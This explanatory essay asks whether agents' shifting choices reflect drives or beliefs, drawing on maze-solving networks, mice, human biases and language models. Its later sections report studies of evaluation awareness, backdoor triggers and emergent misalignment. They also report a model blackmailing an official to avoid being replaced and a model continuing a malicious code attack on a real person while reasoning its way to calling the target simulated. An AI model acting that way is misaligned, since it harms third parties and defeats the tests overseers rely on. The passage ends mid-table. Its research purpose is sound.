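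This is the best argument for the team's interpretation, but it is still tentative. The researchers acknowledged that they didn't yet understand in detail how the rest of the network uses any of these channels. The network could also need several channels because it detects cheese differently in different parts of the maze. Better evidence of a drive would be an intervention that made the mouse less inclined to pursue cheese anywhere in the maze, while the network still represented the cheese's location accurately.

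### Does the network ignore cheese that it has detected?

A follow-up project in 2024 looked for such representations with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activations. To test how far the cheese's influence extended, the researcher used 15×15 mazes without inner walls. Cheese strongly affected the mouse's moves when the two were close, but had little effect at a distance. In most layers, however, probes detected almost perfectly whether the maze contained cheese, wherever it was. Even in the layer that produces the moves, their accuracy was about 90 per cent.

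The mouse probably has some reason for ignoring distant cheese other than the network failing to detect it. This makes one version of the belief explanation less likely, but doesn't show that the cause is a drive. The original image contains the cheese, so a probe can be expected to find traces of it in later layers, and the network may not use everything a probe can read. The researcher also found that adding cheese changed the later layers much more when the mouse was close to it. Either a drive activated by nearby cheese or greater attention to nearby objects could produce this pattern. The project didn't test whether changing those layers would change the mouse's behaviour.

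The follow-up also casts some doubt on whether the network has a goal of reaching the corner. In a maze without walls or cheese, the mouse clearly tended to go to the top right only when it was near an edge or another corner. In the middle of the maze, its moves had no clear direction. If the network had a lasting drive to reach the corner, one would expect the mouse to head there from the middle too. But the network was not trained on mazes without walls, so its behaviour in them may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary mazes.

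### The remaining case for a single goal

Grietzer and Turner accept that a single utility function might still explain the mouse's choices. They imagine an agent that receives some value each turn for being close to the corner and a fixed amount for reaching the cheese. The agent discounts later rewards and doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the game. It could then pursue cheese near the corner more readily because the detour doesn't take it far from the corner. It would value both cheese and the corner, and these values would stay the same in every maze. Grietzer and Turner doubt that such a model would predict the mouse's behaviour well in detail, but think it deserves a fair test.

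An agent with only one goal could also make mistakes outside its training area. Another researcher studied a channel in the network and found that, when the cheese was in the area used for training, activations adding up to more than 30 almost always meant that the way to the cheese was up. The signal was unreliable when the cheese was elsewhere. If the network relies on this signal, it might send the mouse up and away from the cheese even if its only goal is to reach the cheese.

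Another objection is that the two apparent goals result from unusually narrow training. One commenter predicted that a small change, such as putting the cheese in either of two corners or on 25 squares scattered around the maze, would produce a network that nearly always went to the cheese. The commenter also expected a more advanced learning algorithm to do better. Turner thought many such changes would not have this effect, because even a network trained with cheese anywhere in the top-right 15×15 area sometimes went to the corner instead. But he thought scattering the cheese could well produce something closer to a general cheese-seeker.

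If it did, this would show that two apparent goals aren't an inevitable result of reinforcement learning, but not that the original network has only one. The original network was large enough to learn the task, since even a version that Langosco and colleagues trained with a quarter as many channels in each layer learned to get the cheese every time in training.

Turner also argued that the network's learning to go to the corner can't be explained by that goal fitting its training as well as cheese did, because the mouse still had to find the cheese within the 5×5 area to earn any reward. He concluded that the network learned several goals, some of which wouldn't have earned the full reward alone. However, a single strategy of heading for the top right and then looking for cheese nearby would also have worked in training.

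### Later work on the goals of trained agents

Trim and Grayston (2024) also looked inside a maze-solving network and found that it consistently moved the mouse towards the top right even when the maze contained no explicit goal. This tendency therefore doesn't depend on a choice between cheese and the corner. But it is also compatible with a single goal, because an agent that wanted only cheese might sensibly go where it had always found cheese before.

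An apparent preference can also come from how an agent detects objects. Langosco and colleagues found that maze agents seemed to prefer an object of the right colour to one of the right shape. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze and tested them in over 10 million episodes. They attribute the behaviour to agents that had learned to detect the goal through one colour channel of the image, such as red, green or blue. The choice of channel was arbitrary. The behaviour therefore doesn't require a drive for a colour, since the agents may be looking for the goal and using colour to recognise it.

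Researchers can't use outcome devaluation on the maze network as they would on a rat, because a network without memory can't learn during a test that the cheese has become worthless. More complex agents may allow better tests. Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied agents with memory in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. These agents had to explore, find food and survive in a simulated landscape. They had no separate planning system, but they learned to remember several features of food patches and behaved as if they were planning ahead. Researchers could devalue one kind of food for such an agent, then see whether it still travelled to distant patches of that food.

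## Reading an agent's beliefs from its internal activity

Researchers can try to read a trained agent's belief in both contexts of a reversal and then hold that belief fixed. Suppose a delivery robot is at a junction, with a customer to the left and a charger to the right. It turns right 20 per cent of the time in an office but 80 per cent of the time in a warehouse, even though the distances and battery charge are the same. A probe trained on the robot's activations shows that the robot estimates its charge at 70 per cent in the office but only 30 per cent in the warehouse. The researchers then edit the activations in the warehouse to keep the estimate at 70 per cent.

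If the belief explanation is correct, the robot should now turn right only 20 per cent of the time in the warehouse. If the warehouse activates a drive for charging, or draws the robot's attention to chargers, it should still turn right about 80 per cent of the time. A result of 50 per cent would suggest that the belief accounts for half of the difference. Distinguishing a drive from attention would require another test, such as checking whether the robot also searches for chargers that are out of sight.

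A reversal that remains after the edit counts against the belief reading only if the edit changed the belief. If it did, the robot should also act on the new estimate in other situations, for example by accepting a long delivery that it would refuse with a low battery. The edit should change nothing else, because weakening a drive for charging would make the reversal disappear even if the belief hadn't caused it. The reversal might also remain because of another belief, such as that chargers in warehouses are faster.

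### A language model in a grid world

None of the studies below carries out this whole experiment, but Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) estimated both the beliefs and the values of one agent in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*. The agent, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a 9×9 grid. At each step it received a text map of the grid, reasoned in writing and chose one of four directions. The prompt also included its position and whether it had the key, so it had all the information it needed.

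The model made 3,194 decisions in 200 runs. For each one, probes estimated how likely the model took each position to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. Okcu and colleagues then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the values that made the model's moves most probable. The probability of taking action *a* in state *s* is proportional to $e^{g(T(s,a))}$, where *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state the action leads to and *g* is the value of a state.

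They combined the beliefs and values to calculate expected regret, which is how much value an action loses on average compared with the best action in each state the agent might be in. It has two parts:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a))\big]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} g(T(s,a'))\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}\big[g(T(s,a'))\big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the possible states, weighted by the decoded belief. *R* is the belief-action gap, the value an agent loses by not taking the best action given what it believes. *I* is the value of perfect information, the value the agent would gain by learning its true state before choosing.

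Suppose an agent is unsure which of two squares it is on.

| Square | Believed probability | Value of going up | Value of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Second | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Average | | 3.4 | 2.8 |

If the agent goes right, *R* is 3.4 − 2.8 = 0.6. An agent that knew its square would go up from the first and right from the second, for an average of 4.6, so *I* is 4.6 − 3.4 = 1.2. The expected regret is 1.8, but only 0.6 of it comes from failing to act on the belief.

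Okcu and colleagues compared the moves the model made after reasoning with moves they had forced it to make straight from the prompt.

| Average over all decisions | Without reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 |
| Belief-action gap *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 |

After reasoning, the model's moves fitted the decoded beliefs better, although those beliefs had become vaguer. On states not seen in training, the probes' top prediction was within one square of the true position 95.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 60.8 per cent afterwards. The model may still have been tracking its position, since the probes read only the last three tokens (words or parts of words) of the prompt or the reasoning, and the model could still use the map earlier in the text.

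Okcu and colleagues also questioned the model directly. In three cases where it walked into a wall, it correctly reported that the way was blocked. They then looked at 682 points where the model's preferred move changed during its reasoning. They had asked it six questions, about the four neighbouring squares, the key and the door, and the correctness of its answers changed at only 14 of those points. So beliefs about its immediate surroundings explain few of the changes. But the model could have changed its mind about which route was shorter, which the questions didn't cover.

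### What the belief-action gap can miss

The estimate of the model's values is less reliable than the formulas make it seem. Okcu and colleagues fitted one value model to the moves made after reasoning and another to the moves made without it. In states not seen in training, the first correctly predicted only 45.2 per cent of moves and the second only 29.2 per cent. A value model that fits the moves better will tend to produce smaller gaps, so the better fit after reasoning may explain part of the fall in *R*.

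The method also assumes a single value function, which matters for preference reversals. An agent that always knows where it is might have two drives. At a certain junction, one drive is active on 70 per cent of visits and sends it up, and the other is active on the other 30 per cent and sends it right. A single value function fitted to these choices would value going up more than going right by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Each move to the right would then count as a belief-action gap of 0.85, which carelessness could also produce, even though the agent did exactly what its active drive favoured.

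The activations seem to contain enough information for a better prediction. In a separate test with four rooms, a value model trained on the agent's moves predicted 45.4 per cent of them. When Okcu and colleagues trained it on a perfect planner's moves instead, it predicted 96 per cent of them. The agent's moves evidently didn't follow any such simple ranking of the neighbouring squares, whether because of several drives, poor planning or chance.

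Editing the agent's activations usually failed to produce the intended move. Okcu and colleagues could use activations from the last dozen tokens of reasoning to predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move, with a correlation of 0.77. But when they pushed these activations towards a particular move, the model chose it in 3.6 per cent of cases, no more often than after a random push of the same size. Replacing all the activations for those tokens with those from another decision produced the intended move in 20.8 per cent of cases.

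Changing the text worked much better. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence stating that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to that move when it had given its original choice a probability below 70 per cent, and it switched 62.5 per cent of the time when the probability was at least 95 per cent. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6 per cent of cases.

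The edits to activations targeted the move and didn't hold the model's beliefs about its position fixed. They still show a practical obstacle to the ideal experiment. If an edit doesn't change behaviour, researchers can't conclude that the belief is irrelevant, because the edit may have missed the part of the network that the model uses.

### Why decoding a belief isn't enough

A probe can also find information that an agent never uses. The delivery robot's camera might capture a poster with the date on it, and a probe could read the date from the robot's activations even if the date didn't affect what the robot did. Probes on the maze network similarly detected distant cheese that had little effect on the mouse's moves.

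Even when an agent uses a belief, the belief explains an action only in combination with a goal. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) write in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that knowing two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions often makes it possible to predict the third. Observers can usually guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so its actions reveal something about its beliefs. With a language model, they are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. The same difficulty appeared in the proofs about choices, and it explains why the dispute over channel 55 was hard to settle from the location of the cheese alone.

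Researchers also can't assume that a belief they read in one context still holds in another. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model. They found it very difficult to make Gemini drop this identity, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed its beliefs about itself. In scenarios less plausible to Gemini, such as being a secret service agent, it almost always returned to its usual identity when told to stop role-playing. A researcher who assumed that Gemini still believed it was Gemini would count its claim to be Qwen as a lie.

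Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. If they are right, a belief doesn't have to correspond to any one pattern in the network. An agent might consistently behave as if its battery were low but have no internal estimate of its charge that researchers could find and edit.

### Separate components for beliefs and desires

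Some designers avoid this problem by giving beliefs and desires separate components. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built such a network to predict where simulated pedestrians were going. The pedestrians had fixed preferences among 24 places and sometimes wrongly believed that three to five of these places were closed. One component estimated a pedestrian's preferences, and another estimated which places the pedestrian thought were open. The network had to predict the destination from these two estimates and the path so far.

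When Doering and colleagues trained a version of the network without the belief component, its accuracy was within one percentage point of the full network's. A version without the desire component did much worse. Beliefs did matter to the pedestrians, who never set off for a place they thought was closed. But beliefs added little to the predictions because the pedestrians thought few places were closed, and the belief component was poor at identifying those places.

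Editing the components gave a similar result. Replacing a pedestrian's estimated preferences with a preference for another kind of place, such as somewhere to eat, raised the predicted probability of going to one by an average of 14 to 34 percentage points, depending on the test. Marking the pedestrian's actual destination as closed reduced its predicted probability by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 for new ones. The reduction for familiar pedestrians was borderline once the analysis allowed for repeated observations of the same individuals.

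Doering and colleagues also gave the simulated pedestrians the edited beliefs or preferences and let them choose again. The network's first guess matched the new destination in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, though this was tested halfway along the original path, when several destinations were often still plausible. The components also represent an observer's estimates of someone else's mind. Training them required labels with every pedestrian's correct beliefs and preferences, and nobody has such labels for a language model's own beliefs and desires.

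### When a model thinks it is being tested

Whether a model believes it is being tested matters in practice because developers rely on tests to judge whether it is safe. A model that behaves well only when it believes it is being tested may have a single goal and expect bad behaviour to be punished during tests. Signs of a test may instead activate a drive to please the testers, or the model may have learned to behave well only in situations that resemble its safety training. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a related distinction between a fragile model and one that pursues different objectives in different contexts, and notes that behaviour within the tests can't distinguish them.

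Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) describes scenarios in which models had access to a company's emails and could blackmail an official to avoid being replaced. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to assess whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model blackmailed the official 55 per cent of the time when it said the situation was real and 6.5 per cent of the time when it said it was in a test, according to thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*.

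This difference is large, but it is a correlation. A passage quoted by Willison shows that Anthropic sorted the runs by what the model stated in its reasoning, rather than assigning a belief to each run. The model may have become more absorbed in the story in some runs, which could have led it both to call the situation real and to resort to blackmail.

A model's goals can also affect what it states. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos 5 when the model tried to insert malicious code into a real person's software project. It referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation without internet access. They edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of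 evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test.

When asked separately, Mythos 5 said more often than not, with about four additions, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they had said this would cause real harm, although for three of them the gap between answers and actions was no longer clear when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real.

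If Mythos 5's answers reflected what it believed during the attack, a change in this belief did not affect its behaviour. That would suggest a drive to complete the task outweighed any concern about harm. However, the model answered the questions separately from the task, and during the attack it often stated that its targets were simulated. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers use such files too. The follow-up really was a simulation, so some of its doubts may have been justified.

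Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. All of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated rather than real, whereas honest mistakes would probably have gone in both directions. The researchers see this as support for the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches whatever conclusion allows it to continue.

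Motivated reasoning complicates the ideal experiment because a drive can act through a belief. For example, a craving for chocolate can make someone optimistic about the raffle. Holding their estimate of the odds fixed could then make the reversal disappear, even though the craving caused it. Researchers would therefore also have to find out what changed the belief.

### Changing the belief about a test

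Experiments that change the belief can provide better evidence than simply comparing models' outputs. The simplest way is to change the prompt. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model trained to produce a marker when it takes a prompt to be a test. Adding a statement that the situation was not an evaluation almost eliminated the marker. Telling the model that it was deployed had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. As in the grid world, editing the model's activations worked less well than changing the prompt.

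However, a prompt can change more than one belief, and the model may not trust the prompt. Researchers can also make the test environment more realistic without changing the task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, and uses records of AISI's everyday work with a coding assistant for comparison. Some suspicion may be unavoidable, because the most worrying behaviour is possible only in high-stakes tasks that models rarely perform in real use.

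Editing a model's internal activity leaves the prompt unchanged. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, first used probes to look for the belief that it is being tested in six open models. Given one test question and one ordinary user request, the best probe for each model would rank the test question as more test-like over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The test questions also differed from the requests in topic, style and length. These differences could still explain the result, but that is less likely because the researchers built the probes from pairs of prompts matched for all three.

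The probes hardly predicted whether a model would say it thought it was being tested. At least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers gave no sign of this belief, and the correlation between the probe's reading and such remarks was always below 0.19. Yet in three models, pushing the activations towards the "test" end of the probe's direction made these remarks more common or more explicit, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Heidari and colleagues didn't measure whether this also made the models behave more safely.

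In a 2025 experiment by Hua and colleagues, edits to a model's activations made it act more as it would in deployment. This comes closer to the fixed-belief experiment, because the edits changed what the model did and not only what it said about tests. The result suggests that awareness of a test can affect a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the model behaves differently because it expects to be caught or because it has a drive to please.

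A drive to please and the belief about being tested may also be hard to alter separately. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers strengthened internal features of gpt-oss-20b related to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. This increased the model's awareness of testing about as much as strengthening features related to scheming did. An experimenter who strengthened the drive to please might therefore also change the belief, and would have to hold the belief fixed to isolate the drive's effect.

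In AISI's follow-up, Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that it was in an alignment test. Researchers could run such an experiment by suppressing this suspicion in Opus 5.5 and checking that its answers to unrelated questions about its situation also changed. If it then continued the attack as often as Mythos 5, its restraint had depended on the suspicion. If it still refused, the two models probably differ in what they are disposed to do, not only in whether they think they are being tested.

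## Reversals that vary together across many cues

A single reversal fits almost any explanation, but a pattern across many cues and many choices fits fewer. If a smell, a photograph and a sound all shift the same choices in the same proportions, it is simpler to assume that they act through one shared cause than that each affects every choice separately.

### Six cues and four choices

In an invented example, people make four choices, each between a sweet option and another one. Without a cue, 40 per cent take the sweet option in each choice, so a cue reverses the majority if it raises that share by more than 10 percentage points. The table shows how many points each cue adds to that share.

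| Cue | Cake over salad | Bakery voucher over bus ticket | Chocolate raffle over cash | Distant café with pastries over near one without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of cake | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Sound of a whisk | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Smell of baking | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |
| Dessert trolley | 15 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Jar of sweets | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 |
| Smell of melted chocolate | 30 | 25 | 17 | 13 |

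If every cue has its own effect on every choice, describing the table takes 24 numbers. A model with one shared factor needs far fewer. In this model, cue *c* shifts choice *j* by

$$s_{cj} = d_c\, m_j$$

where *d* is how strongly the cue activates the factor and *m* is how strongly the factor affects the choice. That makes ten numbers, but only nine of them are free, because doubling every *d* and halving every *m* leaves the shifts unchanged.

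To test the model, a researcher can fit it to the first five cues and hold out the sixth, melted chocolate. In the first five rows, the shifts are always in the ratio 10 to 8 to 6 to 4. The researcher then measures the effect of melted chocolate on the cake choice alone, finds a shift of 30 points, and predicts shifts of 24, 18 and 12 for the other choices. The real figures are 25, 17 and 13, so each prediction is off by one point. Predicting the average of the first five cues would give 12, 9 and 6, with errors of 13, 8 and 7. If each cue's effects on the four choices were unrelated, the researcher could not use the shift in the cake choice to predict the other three.

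Adding factors weakens the test. Two factors need 16 free numbers, three need 21, and four need all 24, so a four-factor model can fit any table. The same problem arose with rankings, because enough of them could explain any pattern of choices.

The cues also have to be unrelated in other respects. If all six were smells, the factor might be how much attention people pay to smells. Even a successful prediction doesn't show whether the factor is a drive, a belief or a shift of attention.

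### Biases that occur in the same people

Economists and psychologists have looked for shared factors by giving the same people many tests. In *We Are All Behavioural, More, or Less*, Stango and Zinman (2023) measured 17 behavioural biases in a nationally representative panel of American consumers. Most people had several biases, and people with one tended to have others. Stango and Zinman used the correlations to reduce 20 measures (the 17 biases and three standard measures of attitudes to risk and time) to four common factors.

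An earlier analysis of 17 such measures was much less encouraging. According to *The Quest for Parsimony in Behavioral Economics*, the search for common factors "largely fails", because the correlations tend to be low. Measurement error is one likely reason for the difference, since Stango and Zinman found clearer correlations after adjusting for it. If two tests have reliabilities $q_1$ and $q_2$, random error reduces the correlation between them to

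$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_1 q_2}$$

With a true correlation of 0.5 and reliabilities of 0.4, researchers would observe only 0.2.

The number of factors also depends on which measures researchers include. In a 2020 working paper, Stango and Zinman analyzed 29 measures, including cognitive skills and personality, and found eight factors. The biases had an average correlation of −0.25 with cognitive skills, so they may vary together partly because some people handle the tests better than others.

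*Econographics* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2023) measured 21 behaviours in 1,000 Americans, who could earn money from their answers. The correlations between these behaviours formed clear clusters, which the paper summarised with six components. Six shared causes would be a far simpler explanation than 21 separate ones, but common theories of decision-making could not account for all the patterns.

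Different measures of people's willingness to take risks can correlate only weakly. In 2017, Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 such measures. Some had people choose between gambles or do similar tasks, while others asked how often they took certain risks or how they saw themselves. *Risk preference as an outcome of evolutionarily adaptive learning mechanisms* gives the average correlations as 0.08 to 0.20 between measures of the same kind and 0.03 to 0.13 between measures of different kinds.

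Frey and colleagues nevertheless found a general factor for risk. According to *Brain–Behavior Associations for Risk Taking Depend on the Measures Used*, this factor accounted for 61 per cent of the variance their model explained, and seven specific factors, for areas such as health, traffic and lotteries, accounted for the rest. In 109 people retested six months later, the general factor had a reliability of 0.85, higher than that of the behavioural tasks. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, which covers 358 measures of risk preference, likewise found that behavioural tasks were considerably less stable over time than self-reports.

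This complicates explanations of reversals. The general factor might be a lasting attitude to risk, but it might partly reflect a consistent way of describing oneself. The behavioural tasks are closer to the choices that reverse, but they produce the noisiest data.

### Differences between people and changes within one person

Correlations across people can't establish that one person has several drives. Stango and Zinman use "within person" correlation to mean that the same people have several biases, not that a person's biases change together over time. Stango and Zinman (2020), in *Behavioral Biases are Temporally Stable*, measured 25 biases in the same people twice, three years apart, and found them largely stable. A drive activated by context should change much faster.

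For example, suppose the smell of baking shifts Ann's choices by an average of 5 points and Ben's by 20, and a photograph of cake has the same average effects. The effects of the two cues are then perfectly correlated across the two people, but this may be only because Ben is more suggestible than Ann. On days when the smell shifts Ben's choices by 25 points, the photograph may shift them by only 15, and vice versa. If both cues worked through a drive whose strength varies from day to day, their effects on Ben should rise and fall together.

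A better experiment would therefore test each person with many cues on many days. Researchers could make some participants hungry and check whether the effects of every food cue grow by the same proportion, while the effects of cues for company stay the same.

### Changing goals in a maze

Researchers can follow a single animal for hours and look for signs in its movements that its goal has changed. Several teams have applied inverse reinforcement learning, which infers values from actions, to the same recordings of ten thirsty mice. The mice spent seven hours in the dark in a maze with 127 locations. A water port at one location gave water at most once every 90 seconds.

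Ashwood, Jha and Pillow, in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, give each location *s* at time *t* the value

$$r_t(s) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,t}\, u_{k,s}$$

Here *u* is a "goal map" that assigns a fixed value to every location, and α is the weight of that map at each moment. This is the same kind of model as the six-cue one, with moments instead of cues and locations instead of choices. The weights can change only gradually.

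Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to 160 similar trips through the maze and tested it on 40 others. The predictions improved little beyond two maps, one centred on the water port and one on the entrance, which was the way home. Water had the highest value at the start of a trip, and home overtook it after about six seconds. A third map was only a second copy of the water map.

Ten other mice were not thirsty, and for them the model found a map for exploring instead of one for water. A drive for water would explain this difference, but so would an accurate belief that there was nothing to drink, since these mice had no water port in their maze. Removing the thirst but leaving the port in place would have been a better test.

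Other models assume that the animal switches suddenly between goals. Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, predicted behaviour better with sudden switches than Ashwood and colleagues did with gradual change. Zhu and colleagues take this as evidence that goals really change in steps. But in their simulated test, their method already had an advantage when both methods assumed a single goal, so the better predictions don't come only from the switching.

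Ke, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, applied a switching model to much longer stretches of movement, 500 steps each. They let the chance of a switch depend on where the mouse was, and let values depend on where it had just been. The model found goals of getting water, going home and exploring without being given the locations of the port or the entrance. Visits to the port usually came near the end of a "water" stretch, which makes these goals more convincing than a purely statistical grouping.

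### How many goals does a mouse have?

Researchers usually choose the number of goals by testing how well a model predicts movements it wasn't fitted to. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) reports these scores for one to six goals in the mouse maze. The last column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave to the mouse's actual move, assuming the scores use natural logarithms.

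| Number of goals | Score on held-out movements | Typical probability of the actual move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.871 | 42% |
| 2 | −0.760 | 47% |
| 3 | −0.646 | 52% |
| 4 | −0.587 | 56% |
| 5 | −0.546 | 58% |
| 6 | −0.521 | 59% |

The score keeps improving as goals are added, but Sheng and colleagues settle on three. They point out that the gains shrink from the fourth goal on, that the maze has only two obvious things to do (drink and go home), and that Ke and colleagues also used three. Ke and colleagues' predictions improved up to four goals, but the fourth only split exploring into two similar kinds, so they reported three "for simplicity". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the researcher sets the number according to how finely they want to distinguish goals.

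There may also be a technical reason why extra goals keep helping in the model by Sheng and colleagues. The network that selects the active goal receives the mouse's current move as input, along with the earlier ones. If the score relies on those selections, the network can select the goal that best fits a move it has already received, and more goals allow a closer fit.

The number of goals in this model isn't a count of drives. Sheng and colleagues also applied the model to recordings of a robot arm that people controlled remotely. With four goals, it divided the movements into approaching an object, grasping it, carrying it and making minor adjustments. A person who wants only to put a cup on a shelf has to do most of these things in turn, so several inferred goals can be steps towards a single goal.

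The mice could also have one goal and changing beliefs. After drinking, a mouse that knows the port will stay dry for 90 seconds has good reason to leave, even if it is still thirsty. In the model by Ke and colleagues, leaving the port has a value of 1.0 for a mouse in the exploring state, and staying has a value of 0.4. A mouse that wanted only water might also leave, so these values may not reflect a change of goal. Ke and colleagues also found that predictions improved when values could depend on more of the mouse's recent path, possibly because the mice didn't know the whole maze. If a model leaves out what a mouse knows, a change in the mouse's knowledge can look like a change in what it wants.

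### Narrow training with broad effects

A small amount of further training can shift many of a language model's choices together. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code and found that the models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later work in which training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports had a similar effect on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models.

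Training changes the model and not just its situation, so this isn't a preference reversal. But it suggests that one internal change can alter many apparently unrelated choices. In the most striking result in the summary, a single "rank-1 adapter" was enough. This is a small addition to one of the network's calculations that can push the output in only one direction. If every harmful answer had a separate cause, one such push would be unlikely to produce them all.

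In 2025, Chua and colleagues came closer to a reversal by training reasoning models with a backdoor, a trigger in the prompt that switches on the trained behaviour. The same model can then answer the same question differently depending on whether the trigger is present. But the researchers built in the trigger deliberately, so the result shows that training can create such a switch without showing that ordinary training does.

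Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, with some questions affected much more than others. They compared the model's activations before and after the narrow training and found that the changes on training prompts overlapped moderately to strongly with the changes on test questions, which fits a shared cause. They could also use the model's activations on a question before the narrow training to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. In the six-cue example's terms, each question may already have its own weight *m*, and training may then supply the *d*. But similar questions also produce similar activations, so a good prediction might only mean that the model treats similar topics alike.

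It is less clear whether the broad effect is unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues tried different training schedules and found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. In 2026, Soligo and colleagues studied adding a penalty during training to prevent broad misalignment. If this works without weakening the narrow behaviour, then the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment don't have to share a cause.

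OpenAI and Anthropic both published explanations in 2025 that involve personas, the characters a model can adopt. OpenAI reported internal "persona features" that control emergent misalignment, and Anthropic described "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. On this view, the model has learned about many kinds of character from its training text, and narrow training strengthens one of them.

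*Utility Engineering* (2025) instead claims that the preferences of large language models are coherent enough for a single utility function to describe them. If so, a model's choices should be explainable without a separate drive for each context. Khan and colleagues' experiment with a neutral option is a reason for caution, because a forced choice can create an apparent ranking. Coherent answers to one type of question also don't show that the same utility function would fit the model's choices in a different context. And a single ranking can describe the choices of an agent with two motives, such as morality and self-interest.

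### A shared belief or an adopted role

The main objection to inferring a drive from reversals that vary together is that a single belief may cause them all. Signs of a test could include an invented company name, an unusually neat dilemma or a suspiciously convenient password. If a model becomes more cautious, more honest and less willing to break rules whenever it sees one of these signs, a single factor will fit its behaviour very well. But that factor could be the belief that it is being tested rather than a drive to please the testers. Prompts in different languages raise the same problem if each language suggests a particular audience.

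Choices might also shift together because the model is playing a role. A model trained on reckless financial advice, for example, may have learned to play a reckless adviser, who would also give bad advice about health. This could happen even if the model had no lasting disposition towards the outcomes.

The difference between a role and a drive is partly a matter of definition, since a role that lasts for months and guides every action matters about as much as a drive. But the two can lead to different behaviour. Suppose the model manages a customer's savings and can do more damage by first giving sensible advice for a month, so that the customer trusts it with a larger sum. We would expect a model with a drive to cause losses to wait, and a model imitating a reckless adviser to be reckless from the first day, because that is how the character talks.

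### Suppressing the shared feature

If researchers find an internal feature that every cue strengthens, they can weaken it and test whether the reversals shrink. In the melted chocolate example, the predicted shifts were 30, 24, 18 and 12 points. Halving the activation of a shared cause should reduce them to about 15, 12, 9 and 6. If only the first shift fell, to 15, the feature would affect only the choice between cake and salad.

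The researchers should choose the feature using some of the cues and test it on others. As with the maze network, they also need to compare the result with that of a random change of the same size. They should check both the model's answers and its actions for signs that its factual beliefs have changed.

| Shared cause | Linked reversals | Factual beliefs | Further check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive | Shrink together | Stay the same | The model also stops seeking the outcome in new tasks |
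| Belief | Shrink together | Change | Correcting the belief in the prompt has the same effect |
| Role | Shrink together | Usually stay the same | Assigning a different role in the prompt has the same effect |
| Separate causes | Some shrink and others remain | Either | Other features control the remaining reversals |

A drive could change beliefs through motivated reasoning, so a change in beliefs wouldn't completely rule out a drive. The researchers would then have to weaken the feature again while holding the belief fixed.

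An experiment on emergent misalignment has carried out part of this test. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, then used two methods to push its activations towards honesty along a direction found in the original model.

| Version of the model | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
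|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| After training on risky advice | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
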